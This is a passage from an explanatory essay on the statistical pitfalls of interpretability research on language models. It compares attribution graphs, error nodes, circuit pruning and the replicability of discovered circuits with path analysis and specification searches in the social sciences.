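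An exact match with the model's output doesn't validate these choices, because researchers add the reconstruction errors back to the graph as constants. The graph would match even if the transcoder were poor. For example, suppose part of a network squares its input, and the input is 3. A replacement that passes the input along unchanged gives 3, and adding back an error of 6 gives the correct 9. If the input rises to 4, the error should grow to 12, but it stays fixed at 6, so the replacement gives 10 instead of 16.

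Freedman described the same problem in regression. An analyst who interprets a coefficient as an effect assumes that changing the cause doesn't change the residual. If Y = X² and X is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best straight line is flat, so the coefficient is zero and the whole effect of X is in the residual, which changes with X. Error nodes improve on Wright's residuals because researchers can calculate each one and measure its contribution. But error nodes have no incoming arrows, as if nothing earlier in the network affected them.

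### Testing attribution graphs

A match on the original prompt proves little, so the useful tests change something and compare the result with the graph's prediction. Ameisen and colleagues ablated each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how much the features after it changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence calculated from the graph. They also measured how much each ablation changed the model's output. Influence predicted this better than the strength of a feature's direct edge to the output, which predicted it better than the feature's activation.

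A correlation of 0.72 makes the graph useful for deciding what to test next. It doesn't measure whether the graph gets the direction of an effect right, because influence has no sign and the researchers compared it with absolute changes. It may also overstate the graph's accuracy, because the researchers kept the attention patterns fixed in their perturbation experiments. They acknowledge that a direct connection between two features is then "nearly forced" to pass, since the experiment recalculates almost the same linear effect. Longer paths are a better test because they are harder to predict.

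Another test made the same change to the 18-layer model and its local replacement model, then compared the effects layer by layer. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (an angle of 37 degrees), and the squared error was about 0.4 times the squared size of the change. The discrepancies grew over the following layers, with the sizes of the changes diverging much more than their directions. Larger transcoders did no better, and the sizes were even further off. The researchers suspect that the frozen normalisation is a cause. The constant error nodes may also contribute, for the reason given above.

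These results support short paths more than long ones. They are also less encouraging than the case studies, in which interventions usually had the expected effect. One reason is that the tests in the case studies were easier to pass. The researchers typically changed a whole group of features and checked only whether other groups rose or fell. They also usually tried the intervention at several layers and used the one with the largest effect, which gave each hypothesis several chances to pass.

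Pruning causes a further loss. On the prompt about "The International Advanced Security Group", cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 made it small enough for a person to read, but lowered its completeness from 0.87 to 0.70, a drop of about a fifth. Completeness is a share of unsigned input, and it doesn't measure whether the 55 nodes could produce the acronym by themselves.

### Theory trimming and specification searches

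Social scientists have a version of pruning called theory trimming, described in Columbia Public Health's introductory guide *Path Analysis*. The analyst starts with a diagram that fits perfectly because it has as many coefficients as correlations, then deletes an arrow whose coefficient is very small and not statistically significant. If the smaller diagram still fits the data acceptably, the analyst keeps it.

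Trimming makes a diagram testable. If we added an arrow from exercise to mood to the first diagram in the table above, it would fit any correlation between the two. Without that arrow, the correlation has to be 0.3. But the diagrams with the arrows reversed also predict 0.3, so passing the test doesn't show that the arrows point the right way.

Dropping a path differs from pruning a network mainly because the path model is refitted afterward. Suppose Y = 0.5A + 0.1B, and A and B have a correlation of 0.6. If we delete the arrow from B and refit, A's coefficient rises to 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.56 because it now includes part of B's effect. The trimmed equation predicts nearly as well as before, but it overstates the effect of A. A network's weights don't adjust when a researcher deletes an edge, so A's weight stays at 0.5 and the output loses B's contribution. Pruning therefore shows more directly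 what the deleted edge contributed, although other components may still respond to its absence.

An arrow can also look weak because the sample is small. The coefficient of 0.1 would have a standard error of about 0.1 in a sample of 100 people, so an analyst would probably delete the arrow. With 10,000 people the standard error would be 0.01, and the same arrow would be highly significant.

The risk grows when analysts keep adding and deleting arrows until the diagram fits the data, a practice called specification search. MacCallum, Roznowski and Necowitz (1992), in *Model Modifications in Covariance Structure Analysis*, tested it by drawing repeated samples from two large data sets and modifying the model to fit each sample. The modifications could be very inconsistent across samples, and the modified models performed erratically on new data. MacCallum and colleagues recommended comparing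 several models chosen in advance instead. Columbia Public Health similarly advises that path analysis can test a causal model but shouldn't be used to develop one from the data.

### Circuits from different samples and settings

Automated circuit discovery resembles a specification search in which a program may consider tens of thousands of edges. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) tested whether its results replicate in GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. The tasks included the Mary and John task, subject-verb agreement and choosing a later year. They found the circuits with EAP-IG, a refinement of attribution patching that averages slopes over several points between two inputs.

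They measured overlap by dividing the number of edges the two circuits share by the number that appear in at least one of them. If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 72, the overlap is 72 ÷ 128, or 0.56. The average overlap was about the same when they resampled the original prompts with replacement, so that some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. With paraphrased prompts, the average overlap was 0.80, which corresponds to sharing 89 edges out of 100.

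Rewording the prompts did less damage than resampling them. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is fairly robust to changes in wording, even though the selected edges fluctuate with the sample. But the averages aren't quite comparable, because the paraphrasing experiment left out subject-verb agreement.

Changing the settings could have a much larger effect. On the task of choosing a later year, two versions of the method found circuits of 28 and 10 edges in the instruction-tuned Llama model. The circuits shared only three edges, an overlap of 0.086, yet they disagreed with the full model on 19% and 20% of prompts. On the Mary and John task, the lowest overlap was 0.071, or one shared edge between circuits of six and nine. This is weaker evidence of rival explanations, since both circuits disagreed with the model on more than two thirds of the prompts.

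Part of the instability comes from the network itself. When Méloux and colleagues calculated edge effects in GPT-2 small exactly, a typical edge's effect still varied between prompts, with a standard deviation of about half its average. The faster estimates varied more, often with a standard deviation larger than the average. The researchers distinguish this instability, which more data or better estimates might reduce, from non-identifiability, in which several circuits would fit equally well even with unlimited data. MacCallum's inconsistent modifications and equivalent models differ in the same way. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples.

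### Different circuits that do the same job

Low overlap between circuits would matter less if they computed the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task. A model reads five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five again, and has to produce the target. The researchers made five sets of prompts, one with words of mixed frequencies and the others each with words of a different frequency. They used ACDC, which removes edges one at a time and checks the effect, to extract three circuits per set from each of five Pythia language models, 75 circuits in all.

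| Model | Overlap, same word frequency | Overlap, different frequencies | Benefit that carries over to other frequencies | Share of circuit accuracy from the common core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 0.80 | 0.76 | 81% | 71% |
| 160 million | 0.59 | 0.56 | 93% | 67% |
| 410 million | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% | 53% |
| 1 billion | 0.48 | 0.47 | 94% | 45% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.39 | 0.37 | 97% | 14% |

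Circuits for the same word frequency overlapped slightly more than circuits for different frequencies. The difference is statistically reliable and could suggest that the model has separate mechanisms for rare and common words. To check, the researchers started with the common core (the edges found for all five sets of prompts) and added edges that ACDC had selected for only some sets. In the largest model, the added edges helped almost equally with all words, raising accuracy by 76 percentage points on the words they were selected for and by 73 points on other words. The same number of random edges raised it by only 1 point.

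Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on a cue. In six models that used different components for the two tasks, the circuits differed in structure and function.

In the largest Pythia model, circuits for words of the same frequency fall far below the suggested threshold of 0.8, yet a circuit found with one sample worked about as well on prompts from another. The threshold is therefore a good test of whether a list of edges is reproducible, but researchers need to run each circuit on new prompts to test whether it works. The resampled circuits of Méloux and colleagues did worse on that test, disagreeing with the full model on an average of 44% of prompts. The two studies used different search methods, and the Pythia circuits had hundreds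 or thousands of edges, while those in the comparison of settings on Llama had at most 33.

### Low-scoring edges that a circuit needs

The search method matters a lot because a circuit may need edges that score poorly by themselves. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared ACDC with keeping only the edges that EAP-IG scored highest. At equal circuit sizes, in models with at least 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits recovered 79–99% of the full model's accuracy, while the highest-scoring edges recovered 2–15%. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges as ACDC to recover half of the full model's accuracy.

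Ranking edges separately can leave a set that doesn't connect the input to the output. Suppose a signal reaches a head through 20 edges, each carrying 5% of it, and leaves through one edge that carries all of it. The outgoing edge scores 1 and the incoming edges score 0.05 each, so a cut-off of 0.1 would keep the outgoing edge and delete all the incoming ones. ACDC is less likely to do this because it measures the damage after each deletion. As it removes incoming edges, the loss builds up until it stops removing them.

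Some of the discarded edges may have been strong ones that EAP-IG underestimated. Even if none were, a low score is poor evidence that a circuit can do without an edge. A better check is to delete all the low-scoring edges together and see whether the behaviour remains.

### Sufficient and necessary paths

A path is sufficient if the behaviour remains when we keep that path and disable everything else. It is necessary if the behaviour fails when we disable that path and keep everything else. Passing one test is little evidence that a path will pass the other. The table shows the results for a path P that may work together with two others, Q and R.

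| Arrangement | Keep only P | Remove only P |
|---|---|---|
| Only P matters | Works | Fails |
| Either P or Q is enough | Works | Works |
| P and Q are both needed | Fails | Fails |
| Any two of P, Q and R are enough | Fails | Works |
| P does nothing | Fails | Works |

The last two rows are the same, so removing P alone can't show whether it helps produce the behaviour or contributes nothing. Removing P and Q together would show the difference. Backup components, as in the Mary and John circuit, cause the same problem, because the behaviour continues after a path that normally produces it is removed.

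Testing a whole circuit for necessity has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't show whether the model needs every edge. When Bayat Makou and colleagues disabled all the edges of a Pythia circuit and left the rest of the model running, accuracy fell to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to at most 0.44% for the other six, so each circuit contains something the model needs. But in models with at least 160 million parameters, 52–79% of a circuit's edges were missing from at least one equally good circuit for words of the same frequency.

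If a circuit can perform the task without an edge, that edge isn't necessary. Edges that appear in every successful circuit are the best candidates for necessary ones, though another search might find a circuit that works without them. Even so, they may be far from sufficient. In the largest Pythia model, the edges common to all the circuits had only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Adding the edges that ACDC had selected for three or four of the five sets of prompts closed at least 99% of the gap. Many of these added edges are probably replaceable individually, but the circuit doesn't work well without enough of them.

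The result also depends on which connections researchers keep when they test a circuit. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each selected component, including those the search rejected. Under this rule, the common core of the largest model scored 85 percentage points higher than it did with only its own connections. This test can show that a set of components is sufficient, but supporting a claim about a particular path requires keeping only the selected connections.
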